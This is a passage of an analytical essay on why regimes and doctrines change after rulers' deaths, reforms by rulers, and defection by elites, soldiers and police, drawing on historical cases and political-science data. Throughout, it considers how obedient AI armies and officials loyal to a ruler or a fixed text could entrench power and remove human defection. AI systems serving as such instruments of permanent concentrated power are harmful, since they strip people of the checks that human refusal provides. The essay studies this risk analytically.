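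These figures track regimes, so they would show no change even if the group in power had dropped everything the dead ruler believed in. Uzbekistan is a mild example. When Islam Karimov died in 2016, his prime minister, Shavkat Mirziyoyev, took over, although the constitution gave that role to the chairman of the Senate. Two months later, Kendall-Taylor and Frantz called Karimov's death "remarkably unremarkable". Within a few years, Mirziyoyev had freed the exchange rate and released a number of political prisoners, while much the same elite remained in charge.

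### What changed after Stalin and Mao

After Stalin died in March 1953, the Communist Party stayed in power for another 38 years, but its account of itself lasted less than three years. In February 1956, in a closed session of the party's Twentieth Congress, Nikita Khrushchev told the delegates that Stalin had had loyal Communists tortured and shot on false charges, and had built a cult around himself. Khrushchev kept the one-party state and the planned economy, but at the same congress he gave up the doctrine that war with the capitalist countries was inevitable.

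The historian Joseph Torigian argues in *A Hard Act to Follow* (2023) that Khrushchev and, in China, Deng Xiaoping got to the top by intrigue and by securing the support of the army and the security services, not because their colleagues wanted reform.

In an interview, Democracy Paradox's *Deng Xiaoping is Not Who You Think He is*, Torigian describes how a majority of the Presidium, the small body that ran the party, tried to remove Khrushchev in 1957 on the grounds that he was making himself a dictator. Torigian thinks they were right about that. But Khrushchev was on good terms with the KGB and with the defence minister, Marshal Zhukov. He gave Zhukov documents from the KGB's files, and Zhukov summoned an emergency meeting of the much larger Central Committee and opened it by accusing Khrushchev's opponents of wanting to bring back the purges. They had taken part in Stalin's crimes, and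 so had Khrushchev. The doctrinal question of what the party should think of Stalin had also become a way to attack rivals.

In China, Mao chose Hua Guofeng as his heir, and after Mao died in 1976, Hua headed the party, the army and the government. But Deng took power from him. Deng had joined the revolution much earlier than Hua and had helped command one of its decisive battles, so older party members respected him and the generals followed him. While Hua was abroad, Deng met dozens of people to arrange Hua's removal. Hua's advisers told him he could fight back, but he didn't want to put the party through another power struggle.

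According to Torigian, the leadership broadly agreed after the Cultural Revolution that it had to change a great deal to save the revolution. Hua shared this view, though Deng later claimed that Hua had opposed reform. Torigian's interviewer adds that, on the book's account, some of the economic opening usually credited to Deng began under Hua. Torigian won't call the reforms inevitable, since the leaders disagreed about how far and how fast to go. But if he is right about Hua, the struggle decided who would lead the reforms more than whether there would be any. Mao's death was the important event for the doctrine, because he was the one person who could stop his colleagues from acting on what they already believed.

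In the Soviet Union, the succession struggle helped change the doctrine, because attacking Stalin was a way to hurt rivals who had served him. In China, the doctrine would probably have changed without a struggle. AI that prevented a succession struggle could therefore have preserved more of Stalin's legacy, but it would have done little to preserve Mao's.

Sometimes, also, little changes when a founder dies. Vietnam's Communists kept fighting the same war after Ho Chi Minh's death in 1969, under men who had already been running the party for years. Without figures on how often doctrine changes after a ruler dies, it is hard to say how typical any of these cases is.

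### Franco's chosen heir

Francisco Franco, the dictator of Spain, did almost everything Tullock would have advised. In 1969 he named as his successor Prince Juan Carlos, who was 45 years younger and had grown up largely under his supervision. The prince swore to uphold the principles of the National Movement, the regime's only legal political organisation. A 1958 law had declared those principles permanent and unalterable.

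Franco died in November 1975, and Juan Carlos became king two days later without a struggle. The following July the king appointed Adolfo Suárez, a former head of the Movement, as prime minister. By the end of 1976 Franco's own parliament had passed a law that opened the way to free elections, which Spain held in June 1977.

The succession went as planned, and it ended both the regime and its doctrine. Franco had solved the problem of a violent or impatient heir, but he couldn't know what his heir would do with power. An heir who disagrees with the ruler has good reason to hide it until the ruler is dead, and he can swear an oath he doesn't intend to keep. Franco couldn't test his heir beforehand either, because what mattered was how the heir would act after Franco's death.

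### Why an ageless dictator might gain only four years

Caplan argues, as Forethought reports, that the succession problem was by far the biggest source of ideological change in the Soviet Union and China. On Econlib (2010), he wrote that the Soviet Union fell because Gorbachev's half-hearted new generation had taken over, and that Stalin in Gorbachev's place would have murdered a few million people and held on. According to *Oxford’s Anders Sandberg on solar flares, the annual risk of nuclear war* (Wiblin and Harris, 2018), Caplan put the odds at 80% that Stalin would still be ruling Russia if he had found a way not to die of old age.

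Anders Sandberg, then a researcher at Oxford's Future of Humanity Institute, disagreed. He used databases of political leaders to model how age affects a ruler's chance of losing power. Authoritarian rulers stayed in office for about 12 years on average, and removing the effect of ageing from the model added only four years. The risk of losing power was high at first, fell as the ruler got rid of his competitors, and rose slowly later on, partly because of age. Relatively few dictators died of natural causes, and most were brought down by the dangerous people they had surrounded themselves with.

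Sandberg and Caplan can both be right, since Sandberg's estimate concerns years in office and Caplan's claim concerns ideology. If most dictators lose power to colleagues who keep the doctrine, deaths could be a minor cause of turnover and still account for most changes in doctrine.

An average can also hide a few very long reigns. Suppose nine of ten dictators fall to coups in middle age and so gain nothing from eternal youth. If the tenth gains 40 years, the average gain is four. Stalin and Mao resemble the tenth, as each ruled for more than 25 years and died in office. A researcher told Meduza (2023) that personal dictatorships are often unstable early on, but that leaders who have lasted 20 years mostly leave office by dying. Curing ageing would matter far more for such leaders than for the average one.

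Caplan's 80% still looks too high. An 80% chance of Stalin surviving the 65 years from 1953 to 2018 implies a yearly risk of about 0.34%. Ciliberti's figure for the average empire is the same, even though an empire can replace a ruler who loses a power struggle. But Sandberg's model also has a weakness. No dictator has ever reached the age of 150, so the model has to assume that an ageless dictator would face the same risks as ordinary ones. A ruler with a century's practice at spotting conspiracies might be much safer, or his colleagues might become desperate.

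### Who inherits an obedient state

The succession dilemma exists because rulers depend on other people. A crown prince is dangerous if he can recruit officers, as is a worried elite that commands troops. If obedient AI systems replaced those officers and troops, an impatient heir would have nobody to recruit and the elite would have no forces to command, so the ruler would be much safer from potential successors during his lifetime. What happens after his death would depend on whom or what the AI is loyal to.

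**If the AI obeys a named person**, the ruler could leave it a sealed instruction about whom to obey next, and change the name as often as he liked. An heir who doesn't know he is the heir has no reason to seize power early. This would nearly solve Herz's problem. Human courts couldn't rely on it because somebody had to keep the secret and then enforce the will. With AI, the danger would come from anyone who can alter the instruction or control what the AI learns about the ruler's health. If the ruler names no one, as Peter did, the state's entire armed force has no commander, and the first person to gain control of it takes over the state. Naming an heir also doesn't protect the ruler's doctrine, because the heir could do as he liked, as Franco's could.

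If China's army had consisted of AI loyal to whoever held the top posts, Hua would probably have kept his job. He held those posts and Deng didn't, so Deng's reputation among the generals would not have helped him. Torigian's account suggests that China would still have begun to reform. The Soviet case would have been harder, because the AI would have had to determine whether a majority of the Presidium could dismiss Khrushchev or only the Central Committee could.

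AI's loyalty to an office would also make people compete more fiercely to win that office or influence how it is filled, because a losing candidate would no longer have the friends in the army that let him bargain with the winner in a human regime. Evidence from European monarchies suggests that a succession rule should at least identify one clear successor. AI that reliably enforced such a rule would remove the need for a young and patient heir, so a state could elect its leaders with much less risk of civil war than medieval Poland or Denmark faced.

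When AI systems are loyal to a fixed text, nobody inherits command of them, so a leader's death doesn't start a fight over it. Spain's police and civil service would have refused to carry out the reform of 1976 if they had been AI systems loyal to the principles of 1958, even though the king, the prime minister and parliament all wanted the reform. If the text leaves everyday decisions to a human official, people will still compete for that post, but the winner can't change the doctrine.

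China's Communist Party saved itself by changing, but a regime bound by an unamendable text can't do that. Poland kept its elective monarchy until 1791, when it adopted hereditary succession as part of a constitution meant to strengthen the state, but its neighbours conquered it before the new rule came into use. An unamendable text would have ruled out even that late attempt at reform.

### Rulers who do not die

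Rulers have often put off the question of succession by trying to prolong their lives. 80,000 Hours' *Risks of stable totalitarianism* notes that several Chinese emperors took immortality elixirs, some of which were probably poisonous, and that Kim Il-Sung of North Korea received transfusions of young people's blood. Nursultan Nazarbayev of Kazakhstan spent millions on longevity research that reportedly produced only a yogurt drink. Even so, the average age of dictators has risen from 55 to 65 since 1950, according to the political scientist Jacob Nyrup, while that of democratic leaders has stayed at around 55. Two possible reasons are that medicine has improved and that dictators have become better at holding on to power.

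If medicine abolished ageing, it would solve half of the dilemma, because a ruler's supporters would no longer need to worry about who would reward them after his death. But it would worsen the other half. The son in Tullock's argument is wise to wait only because his father will die, whereas an immortal's heir would have to choose between giving up and killing him. Eternal youth might make a ruler's family and generals more dangerous if he still depended on human guards. With obedient AI guards he could probably ignore them, and his doctrine would then last as long as he believed it.

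A ruler might instead leave behind an emulation of his brain or, as 80,000 Hours suggests, an AI system with instructions to keep pursuing his goals. Someone would then have to decide which version of him to preserve. Torigian says that Mao asked Deng in 1975 to repair the damage of the Cultural Revolution, then grew afraid that Deng was going too far. Deng believed throughout that he was doing what Mao wanted. A copy of Mao's mind made when he gave Deng the task might have kept Deng in office, while one made after he grew afraid would probably have dismissed him, so whoever chose between the copies would have chosen China's doctrine.

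## Changes ordered by the rulers themselves

A ruler who stops believing in a doctrine, or comes to believe in a different version of it, can change it while still in power by ordering his subordinates to follow the new version. Mikhail Gorbachev changed Soviet communism this way between 1985 and 1991, and two popes changed parts of Catholic teaching and worship this way in the 1960s. All three held office legitimately, and most of the people under them obeyed.

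### What Gorbachev ordered

The Politburo, the small committee at the top of the Soviet Communist Party, didn't know it was choosing a reformer when it made Gorbachev General Secretary in March 1985. Archie Brown, an Oxford political scientist, argues in *Gorbachev and Perestroika* (2010) that Gorbachev was the only member who was a reformer by disposition. He bases this on transcripts of Politburo meetings and on members' memoirs and interviews. Gorbachev didn't know how far he would go either. Treisman, drawing on Gorbachev's memoirs in *Democracy by mistake* (2020), writes that Gorbachev was aiming for a humane socialism, led by a reinvigorated Communist Party within unchanged borders.

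In 1987 Gorbachev began to speak approvingly of "pluralism", a word Soviet writers had previously used only as an insult. *Mikhail Gorbachev* (Brown, 2021) describes a Politburo meeting that October at which Heydar Aliyev objected to the word as a western import. Anatoly Lukyanov, a Central Committee secretary, said that the party "will not divide power with anyone". Gorbachev removed Aliyev from the Politburo the same year. In the summer of 1988 he persuaded a party conference to approve contested elections to a legislature with real powers, and the first took place in March 1989. A year later, with the Central Committee's agreement, the new legislature took the party's guaranteed "leading role" out of the constitution.

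His colleagues could dilute some of this. They made him drop the statement that the Soviet Union had built an "authoritarian-bureaucratic model of socialism", and he settled for "methods" instead of "model". But the General Secretary had so much authority that they couldn't stop him.

Economic reform went much more slowly than foreign policy reform. To transform foreign policy, Gorbachev needed to replace only a handful of people, and he did so within a year. The economy had scores of ministries, factory managers all over the country, and regional party secretaries whose jobs existed partly to coordinate the plan. Brown points out that any of them could obstruct a reform or do nothing. Gorbachev himself wanted only some market elements at first. By the time he accepted a full market economy in principle, in 1990, his popularity was falling, and freeing the price of subsidised food would have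 made most people poorer before it made them richer.

By then Gorbachev was losing control. Free speech and free elections had let nationalists organise in the republics, and his own reforms had reduced the powers of his office. Some of the men who had objected to his policies tried to depose him in August 1991. They failed, but the Soviet Union broke up that December, which he had never intended.

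Soviet doctrine ended before the Soviet regime did. In December 1988 Gorbachev told the United Nations that every country had the right to choose its own system. His English interpreter reread the speech in 2020 and found hardly a trace of Marxism-Leninism. Brown (2013), in *Did Gorbachev as General Secretary Become a Social Democrat?*, concludes that he did, and that the party's main programmes of 1990 and 1991 were essentially social democratic. Many party officials had no intention of carrying them out.

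### The Second Vatican Council

John XXIII was nearly 77 when the cardinals elected him pope in October 1958, and many of them expected him to be a caretaker. Three months later he announced a council of the world's Catholic bishops, the first since 1870. When it opened in October 1962, he asked the bishops to spend less effort condemning errors and more presenting the faith in a way modern people could understand. He insisted that the substance of the faith would stay the same.

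The Curia, the Vatican's permanent staff, had prepared the drafts, and many bishops thought them too defensive. In November 1962 a majority voted to stop discussing the draft on revelation but fell short of the two-thirds they needed. John withdrew the draft anyway. He died the following June, before the council had approved any documents, and his successor, Paul VI, chose to continue the council.

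The bishops approved the document on the liturgy by 2,147 votes to 4. It kept Latin as the language of the Roman rite but allowed more use of local languages. Paul VI then went much further than the text required. He issued a new order of Mass in 1969, and within a few years most Catholics heard the whole service in their own language.

The council seems to have contradicted an earlier pope on religious liberty. In 1864 Pius IX condemned the proposition that everyone is free to profess whichever religion he judges to be true. In 1965 the council declared, by 2,308 votes to 70, that every person has a right to religious freedom and that the state should protect it in law. The declaration also says it leaves untouched the traditional doctrine about duties towards the true religion. Theologians still disagree about whether it reversed the old teaching or developed it. The French archbishop Marcel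 Lefebvre thought it was a reversal, and his followers still reject the declaration.

The reform never threatened the papacy. Paul VI could also refuse a change, as he did with contraception. He took the question away from the council and in 1968 kept the ban, against the advice of most of the commission that had studied it. The Church's government stayed much the same while parts of its teaching and nearly all of its public worship changed.

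### Democratization by mistake

Treisman, a political scientist, studied how often autocrats give up power on purpose. He began with 316 episodes between 1800 and 2015 that counted as democratization on at least one of eight definitions, and dropped 46 that turned out not to match any real reform. He wrote a history of each of the remaining 270 and judged whether the rulers had made a mistake that contributed to the outcome. He defines a mistake as a choice with a worse expected result for the ruler than another choice he could have made, so a reasonable gamble that fails doesn't count.

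Averaged over the eight definitions, 74% of democratizations followed at least one mistake. Rulers democratized deliberately in 23% of cases, and in the other 3% they were overthrown without making a clear mistake. Treisman sorted the mistakes into ten kinds. Half of the episodes involved at least two mistakes.

| Mistake | Share of democratizations |
| --- | --- |
| Alienating the army or security services | 26% |
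| Repression that provokes more opposition | 22% |
| Mishandling an election or referendum | 22% |
| A major failure of domestic policy | 18% |
| A major failure of foreign policy, such as a lost war | 17% |
| Alienating civilian allies or splitting the elite | 15% |
| Refusing concessions that would have calmed or divided opponents | 13% |
| Too little repression, surveillance or censorship | 12% |
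| Concessions that strengthen opponents | 10% |
| Handing power to a secret democrat or a weak defender of the regime | 8% |

Only a minority of democratizations began with reforms that the ruler ordered, even counting the deliberate cases. Gorbachev's reforms are an example of what Treisman calls the "slippery slope", in which concessions strengthen opponents. Franco's choice of Juan Carlos belongs in the last row.

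Treisman made almost all of these judgements himself, knowing that the regimes had fallen, which makes mistakes easier to see. An assistant who recoded 14 of the episodes from the same sources also attributed 12 of them to mistakes. A bigger limitation is that Treisman looked only at countries that democratized. This excludes dictators who made the same errors and survived, and those who lost power to another dictator, so the figures don't show how dangerous any of these mistakes is.

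### Did Gorbachev have a choice?

On Econlib (2009), Caplan wrote that strict internal security and nuclear weapons could have kept Soviet communism going forever, and that Gorbachev would still have been dictator if he had made the right decisions. In a later commentary on Orwell, *The Theory and Practice of Oligarchical Collectivism Book Club Commentary, Part 6* (Bet On It), he added that Gorbachev didn't see the danger until only mass murder could have kept him in power, and that he was too squeamish for it. Caplan thinks this is typical, because revolutions bring bloodthirsty true believers to power, but a stable regime attracts cautious careerists, who eventually outnumber them.

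Others think Gorbachev had little choice. Yegor Gaidar, who led Russia's first market reforms after the Soviet collapse, argued that the fall in oil prices in the mid-1980s left the state unable to pay for imported grain. Readers of Caplan's post made similar points, and one thought Russians already knew too much about western life for anyone to reimpose Stalinism. Gorbachev later wrote that in 1985 the whole leadership had agreed that things couldn't stay as they were.

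But agreeing that something must change doesn't mean agreeing to contested elections. Brown notes that the economy was stagnating in 1985 but not in crisis, that the dissident movement was weaker than it had been ten or twenty years earlier, and that communist states with far worse economies have survived. Economic trouble also doesn't easily explain why Gorbachev put political reform first. He could have tightened discipline instead, or freed prices without loosening political control, as China did.

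The national pressures were much harder to resist, but only after Gorbachev had let people speak and vote. Brown doubts that secession would have reached the political agenda without those reforms, and thinks that no democratic union could have kept the three Baltic republics. So Caplan seems right about 1985, though those who say Gorbachev had little choice are closer to right about 1990. "Forever" still goes far beyond the evidence. North Korea shows that a poor communist state can last for decades, but that is little evidence that one could last for centuries.

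It is also unclear how much of this was a mistake. Under Treisman's definition, a leader who gives up power because he cares more about avoiding bloodshed has not made a mistake. Gorbachev's early concessions were probably a mistake given what he wanted in 1985, but by 1989 he wanted something else.

### Obedient officials and a reforming ruler

If Soviet ministries and factories had run on AI that was loyal to Gorbachev or to his office, nobody would have stalled his reforms. Gorbachev wrote in 2021 that 1987 and 1988 would have been the right time for far-reaching economic reform. Obedient AI would have carried out the half-measures he favoured at the time, and later the market economy, as fast as he ordered them, but it wouldn't have given him the idea of far-reaching reform any sooner. It would still have ended the planned economy earlier, because officials who obstruct a reform, often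 to protect their jobs, also protect the old doctrine.

Obedient AI might also make rulers more willing to reform. According to Brown, China's leaders have feared political reform much more than market reform, because political reform takes away their means of control. A ruler whose police will always obey him can allow free debate for a year and then end it. Reform threatens his power less, so he can take more risks with the doctrine. However, he would still have to be willing to order an end to the debate, and Gorbachev mostly wasn't willing to give such orders.

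If AI is loyal to an office, a later holder of that office can also reverse a change in doctrine. Benedict XVI gave priests much wider freedom to use the old Latin Mass in 2007, and Francis restricted it again in 2021. Human bishops applied both decisions unevenly, whereas AI loyal to the papacy would have applied each one everywhere.

Only officials loyal to a fixed text would have blocked these reforms, and they would block the founder's reforms too. The Bolsheviks' programme of 1919 committed them to replacing trade with planned distribution. By 1921 the country was starving and sailors at the Kronstadt naval base had revolted, so Lenin legalised private trade. If his officials had been AI systems loyal to the 1919 programme, they would have refused to carry out this change, even though he had led the party that wrote the programme, and his regime might well have fallen.

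The text also has to contain the doctrine itself. Franco's "unalterable" principles of 1958 committed Spain to laws inspired by Catholic doctrine. When the Second Vatican Council changed the Church's position on religious liberty, Spain had to follow, and it passed a law on religious freedom in 1967. AI loyal to Franco's text would presumably have enforced that law, because the text left the doctrine to Rome, which could change it.

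### When several people must agree

A regime could make such changes rarer by giving several controllers joint command of its AI. Suppose each of five controllers has a 10% chance of coming to favour a particular change of doctrine in the next decade, independently of the others. The chance of the change would be 10% under a sole ruler, 0.9% if a majority of the five had to favour it, and one in 100,000 if all five did. In practice, colleagues live through the same events and read the same reports, so their opinions tend to move together. China's leaders, for example, broadly agreed on the need for change after the Cultural Revolution.

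Joint rule can also preserve a doctrine that nobody believes in any more. If all five controllers want to replace it but each wants a different replacement, the old doctrine stays in force, and obedient AI keeps enforcing it. Human officials would probably notice that their superiors had lost faith in it and stop enforcing it.

Controllers who can each block a change to the regime may also be unable to agree on anything else. In the old Polish parliament, a single deputy could veto a whole session's legislation. Only one parliament passed any laws during the thirty-year reign of Augustus III. The constitution of 1791 abolished the veto, but this came too late to save the country.

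Yugoslavia broke apart instead. After Tito died in 1980, command of the army passed to an eight-member presidency, with one member from each republic and province. In May 1991 Serbia and its allies blocked the Croatian member from taking his turn as chairman, which left the army without a working commander-in-chief. Croatia and Slovenia declared independence the next month, and war followed. Obedient AI would not have settled that dispute. Its designers would have had to decide in advance whether it should stand idle when its controllers disagree or keep following the last orders they agreed on. If each controller had his own AI forces, those forces could have fought one another with no soldiers to hesitate.

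In his essay for Forethought, MacAskill describes an international version of joint rule, in which two countries agree on a treaty and build all their military and police AI to enforce it. Each would need to verify what the other's systems are loyal to, and he thinks better tools for reading an AI's internal workings could make this possible. Neither country could then leave the treaty just because its government had changed its mind. He thinks some of these treaties would benefit both sides by avoiding the losses of war, and that not all of them would have to be permanent.

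### Whether better advice would help

MacAskill also expects advanced AI to forecast events so well that leaders would be much less likely to lose power through a mistake. Treisman's figures give a rough upper limit on this effect. If perfect advice prevented every democratization that followed a mistake, about a quarter of democratizations would still happen, and the average time before one would be nearly four times as long. Nearly nine in ten of those remaining would be deliberate, though foreign pressure contributed to some of these.

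Real advice would do less, because overconfident people often ignore good advice. *Democracy by mistake* (Treisman 2017), an earlier version of the study, linked the mistakes to overconfidence and the illusion of control. According to Treisman's later essay for general readers, *Democracy by Mistake* in Asterisk, Adolphe Thiers begged King Louis-Philippe of France in 1848 to extend the vote from about 0.5% of the population to 0.8%. The king refused and soon had to flee the country. He might have trusted an AI with an excellent record more than he trusted Thiers. But a ruler chooses his AI adviser and can have it retrained, and he might prefer one that agrees with him. Treisman suggests that collective leaderships may vet their policies better than a single dictator, so a second controller might be as useful as a better adviser.

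Advice is even less useful when the ruler's aims have changed. Early in 1989 Vadim Medvedev, a Politburo ally of Gorbachev, correctly warned him that his promises of free choice would cause a crisis in Eastern Europe. Gorbachev replied that the people there would have to decide for themselves how to live.

### Rulers who expect to change their minds

A committed ruler who studied Gorbachev's career might worry about becoming like him. MacAskill thinks technology may eventually let people make their own beliefs permanent, so that a zealot could ensure he never doubts his religion. Long before that, a ruler could order his AI to ignore any later instruction that contradicts the doctrine, including his own, so that he couldn't use the AI to abandon the doctrine if he changed his mind.

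Ulysses knew that the song would deceive him, but a ruler can't tell in advance whether a change of mind in twenty years will come from being deceived or from learning something. A ruler who is completely sure of his doctrine would see any future doubt as corruption and want protection from it, but he may not expect to have doubts, and so may see no need to bind himself. Binding himself would also take away some of his power immediately, because he could no longer adjust the doctrine when it became inconvenient.

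Binding other people is more attractive than binding oneself. The philosopher Jon Elster, who made Ulysses the standard example of self-binding, later decided that people who write constitutions are often trying to bind others. Franco declared his principles permanent when he was 65 and kept the power to make laws himself. A ruler with obedient AI could do this more reliably by having it obey him until he dies and a fixed text afterwards. He could change the doctrine for as long as he lived, and whatever he believed at the end would become permanent. MacAskill accepts that a dictator might reflect on his values or even cede power, but he doubts that many would reflect seriously, since nobody could make them listen to an opposing argument.

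A cautious ruler could partly bind himself by telling his AI to carry out a change of doctrine only if he repeats the order after a fixed delay. This would protect him from orders he gave on a whim or during a bad month. A two-year delay would not have stopped Gorbachev, who was more radical in 1990 than in 1988, or John XXIII, who spent nearly four years preparing his council. A five-year delay would have stopped John, who died a little over four years after announcing the council.

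## Defection by elites, soldiers and police

A ruler needs other people to carry out his orders, whether he wants to change a doctrine or preserve it. Quinlivan (1999), in *Coup-Proofing*, notes that the United States has slightly more than 2 police officers for every 1,000 people, while a government holding down serious unrest may need as many as 20 police and soldiers, as in Northern Ireland. At these rates, a country of 50 million needs between 100,000 and a million of them, besides the officials who pay and direct them. Any of these people can defect by refusing orders, standing aside or changing sides.

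### How autocrats lose power

Most autocrats who lose power against their will lose it to people who work for them. In *The Politics of Authoritarian Rule* (2012), Svolik counted 316 authoritarian leaders who lost office by unconstitutional means between 1946 and 2008, which excludes natural deaths, elections, votes by a ruling body and hereditary successions. He could establish how 303 of these leaders fell.

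| What ended the leader's rule | Leaders | Share |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Removal by regime insiders | 205 | 68% |
| Popular uprising | 32 | 11% |
| Public pressure to democratise | 30 | 10% |
| Assassination | 20 | 7% |
| Foreign intervention | 16 | 5% |

The insiders Svolik counts include politicians, such as the colleagues who removed Khrushchev in 1964, and officers, such as those who overthrew Kwame Nkrumah of Ghana in 1966.

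Insiders often replaced the leader and kept the regime. Geddes and colleagues found that treating every change of leader as a change of regime understates the stability of autocracies by about 50%. Kendall-Taylor and Frantz report in *The Rising Threat of Revolt in Autocracies* that coups have removed a smaller share of autocrats since the Cold War and that popular revolt is becoming more common. But revolts depend on defection too. Svolik's example of a dictator defeated by the masses is Nicolae Ceaușescu of Romania, who fell only after his army stopped shooting.

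Svolik also explains why insiders are so dangerous to a dictator. A dictator usually starts out needing allies, but he has a motive to take more power at their expense. No court will enforce the bargain between them, so the allies can restrain him only by threatening to overthrow him. Each power grab he gets away with weakens this threat. A few dictators, such as Stalin after his purges, become so strong that their allies can't threaten them at all, though Svolik thinks this is rare. Something else then has to end their rule, such as Stalin's stroke or the invasion that toppled Saddam Hussein.

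### The guardianship dilemma

An army strong enough to protect a ruler is also strong enough to remove him. Political scientists call this the guardianship dilemma. The ruler seems forced to choose between a strong army that may overthrow him and a weak one that leaves him exposed to everyone else. If so, the risk of a coup should be highest when a serious threat forces him to build up his army.

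McMahon and Slantchev (2015), in *The Guardianship Dilemma*, argue that this conclusion is wrong, because a general who overthrows the ruler inherits the ruler's enemies. In their model, a loyal general keeps his privileges, worth *b*, if he defeats the outside threat, which he does with probability *p*. Attempting a coup involves a loss of *c* and succeeds with probability *q*. If it succeeds, he must still defeat the same threat to enjoy the full value of ruling, which is set at 1. A coup is therefore better for him than loyalty only if *p*(*q* − *b*) is greater than *c*.

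For example, a general might have privileges worth 0.4, lose 0.1 by attempting a coup, and have a 75% chance of succeeding. If he also has a 75% chance of beating the outside enemy, the left side of the formula is about 0.26, which is more than the 0.1 he would lose, so he should attempt the coup. If a stronger enemy reduces his chance of winning to 25%, the left side falls to about 0.09 and he should stay loyal.

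McMahon and Slantchev conclude that a ruler who knows how serious the threat is can always keep his army loyal by adjusting its resources and rewards, though this sometimes makes the army less effective. The dilemma returns when the generals know more about the threat than he does. If he prepares for a large threat and they can see that it is small, they are free to turn that army on him. Talmadge and Piplani (2016), in *When War Helps Civil–military Relations*, found that the risk of a coup falls during prolonged wars between states, as this argument would predict.

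Generals can also betray a ruler by doing nothing when a crowd or a rebel army tries to overthrow him. Paine (2022) argues in *Reframing the Guardianship Dilemma* that dictators fear competent armies mainly for this reason. Such armies often survive a change of regime intact, so their officers have little reason to risk much for the old ruler. In Paine's view, a competent army stays loyal only when it faces a radical movement that threatens the whole elite.

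### Coup-proofing and its cost

Some rulers have made coups rare. Syria had fifteen successful coups between 1949 and 1970. Hafez al-Asad, who seized power in November 1970, then ruled until he died in 2000.

Quinlivan uses the term "coup-proofing" for the methods Asad, Saddam Hussein and the Saudi royal family used to prevent coups. They gave the most sensitive posts to relatives or to members of their own tribe or sect. They built a second army to balance the regular one, and several security agencies to watch the officers and one another. Iraq had learned the danger of having only one such agency when its head nearly overthrew the government in 1973. All three regimes also trained their regular officers well. A well-trained officer understands how much force he would need to defeat the second army, which makes him less likely to try. The more units he has to recruit, the more likely someone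 is to discover the plot.

But loyal people are scarce. Asad's sect, the Alawites, made up about 12% of Syria's population. Quinlivan calculated that if every Alawite man aged 20 to 39 had joined the security forces, they would have numbered 13.7 per 1,000 Syrians, fewer than the 20 that a serious internal conflict can require. So a large army had to include people the regime didn't trust.

Coup-proofing also makes armies worse at fighting, because keeping officers apart makes it hard for them to work together. Iraq's former chief of staff said that Saddam's second army, the Republican Guard, invaded Kuwait in 1990 without his knowledge. *The Dictator's Army* (Talmadge 2015) argues that regimes afraid of coups waste military power in how they handle promotion, training, command and information. *Coup-Proofing and Military Effectiveness in Interstate Wars, 1967–99* (Pilster and Böhmelt 2011)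 found that the more a country coup-proofed relative to its opponent, the worse it did on the battlefield. *Civil-military Pathologies and Defeat in War* (Narang and Talmadge 2018) found that regimes that coup-proof also seem substantially less likely to win wars, even after allowing for regime type and material strength. Powell (2017) cites several other studies which found that coup-proofing does reduce coups.

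Rulers can loosen these controls when another threat worries them more. Talmadge (2013), in *The Puzzle of Personalist Performance*, shows that Iraq's army became quite effective late in its war with Iran, after Saddam changed his mind about which threats mattered most. McMahon and Slantchev doubt that a ruler should ever prefer incompetent officers, and think he would do better to appoint a capable general and give him fewer resources.

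### Whether defection decides uprisings

In an uprising, ordinary soldiers and police facing a crowd often have to decide whether to obey. Stephan and Chenoweth, in *Why Civil Resistance Works* (2008), studied 323 major resistance campaigns between 1900 and 2006 and judged each by whether it achieved its stated aims. Nonviolent campaigns succeeded 53% of the time and violent ones 26%. Stephan and Chenoweth think defection explains part of the difference. A soldier who tries to join armed rebels may be killed by them, but an unarmed crowd doesn't threaten him, and an order to shoot unarmed people may turn him against the government. They later expanded the study into a book, which found that defection by the security forces increased a campaign's probability of success by 60%, according to E-International Relations' review, *Why Civil Resistance Works*.

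This doesn't show how much difference defection makes, because soldiers may defect when they see that the regime is about to fall. In the AXRP interview *Tom Davidson on AI-enabled Coups*, Davidson describes the political scientist Naunihal Singh's theory that soldiers in a coup mainly want to avoid bloodshed and end up on the winning side, so each acts on what he expects the others to do. Plotters often seize the radio station first because a confident announcement, if nobody contradicts it, can convince the whole army that the coup has already succeeded.

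Suppose that of 100 uprisings, 40 face regimes that are bound to fall and 60 face regimes that are bound to survive. Soldiers can partly tell which is which, and they defect from 30 of the doomed regimes and 10 of the secure ones. Uprisings with defections would then succeed 75% of the time and the others only 17%, even though no defection changed the outcome. The true effect of defection is probably between zero and what the raw figures suggest, because soldiers who expect a regime to fall can bring it down by acting on that belief. The order of events in individual cases is better evidence of whether defections caused a regime to fall.

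### Tehran, Bucharest and Moscow

By February 1979 the Shah of Iran had left the country and Ayatollah Khomeini had returned to enormous crowds, but the army still formally supported the Shah's last prime minister, Shapour Bakhtiar. Conscripts had been deserting for months. On the night of 9 February, soldiers of the Imperial Guard attacked pro-Khomeini air force technicians at a base in Tehran. The technicians fought back, civilians joined them, and over the next two days crowds captured police stations and arsenals. On the morning of 11 February, the senior commanders met to decide whether to keep fighting with troops they could no longer count on. They declared the army neutral and ordered the soldiers back to barracks. Bakhtiar's government fell the same day.

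The Shah's commanders stood aside during the Iranian revolution, and within a week the revolutionaries had shot four of his generals. Paine's argument implies that the commanders should have stayed loyal, because Khomeini's movement was so dangerous to the old elite. They may have misjudged Khomeini, or thought they had too few reliable soldiers left for their own loyalty to matter.

Romania's army obeyed at first, firing on protesters in Timișoara on 17 December 1989. Two months earlier, the authorities in Leipzig had backed down from a similar confrontation. On 21 December a crowd that Ceaușescu had assembled in Bucharest turned against him, and that night his forces killed dozens of people in the city centre. The next morning his defence minister, Vasile Milea, died of a gunshot wound. His death was officially a suicide, but many soldiers believed Ceaușescu had ordered it.

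Ceaușescu gave Milea's job to General Victor Stănculescu, who had helped command the repression in Timișoara and had since had a healthy leg put in plaster to avoid doing more. Stănculescu ordered the troops back to barracks and urged Ceaușescu to leave by helicopter. Three days later a firing squad shot Ceaușescu and his wife after a trial that Stănculescu had helped arrange. He seems to have worked out that Ceaușescu would lose and then acted to ensure it, rather than changing sides out of conscience.

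The men who detained Gorbachev in August 1991 included the defence minister, the interior minister and the head of the KGB. They sent tanks into Moscow on 19 August but failed to arrest Boris Yeltsin, Russia's elected president, who stood on a tank outside the Russian parliament and called the takeover illegal. They planned to storm the building on the night of 20 August. Officers of Alpha, the KGB unit assigned to lead the assault, thought it would cause a massacre and refused to go in. Several senior generals also turned against the plan. Accounts differ about who refused first, and nobody seems to have wanted to put the order in writing. The defence minister withdrew the troops on 21 August.

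The refusals in Bucharest and Moscow came while the outcome was still uncertain, and decided it within hours. The generals in Tehran were closer to recognising a defeat that earlier desertions had helped cause.

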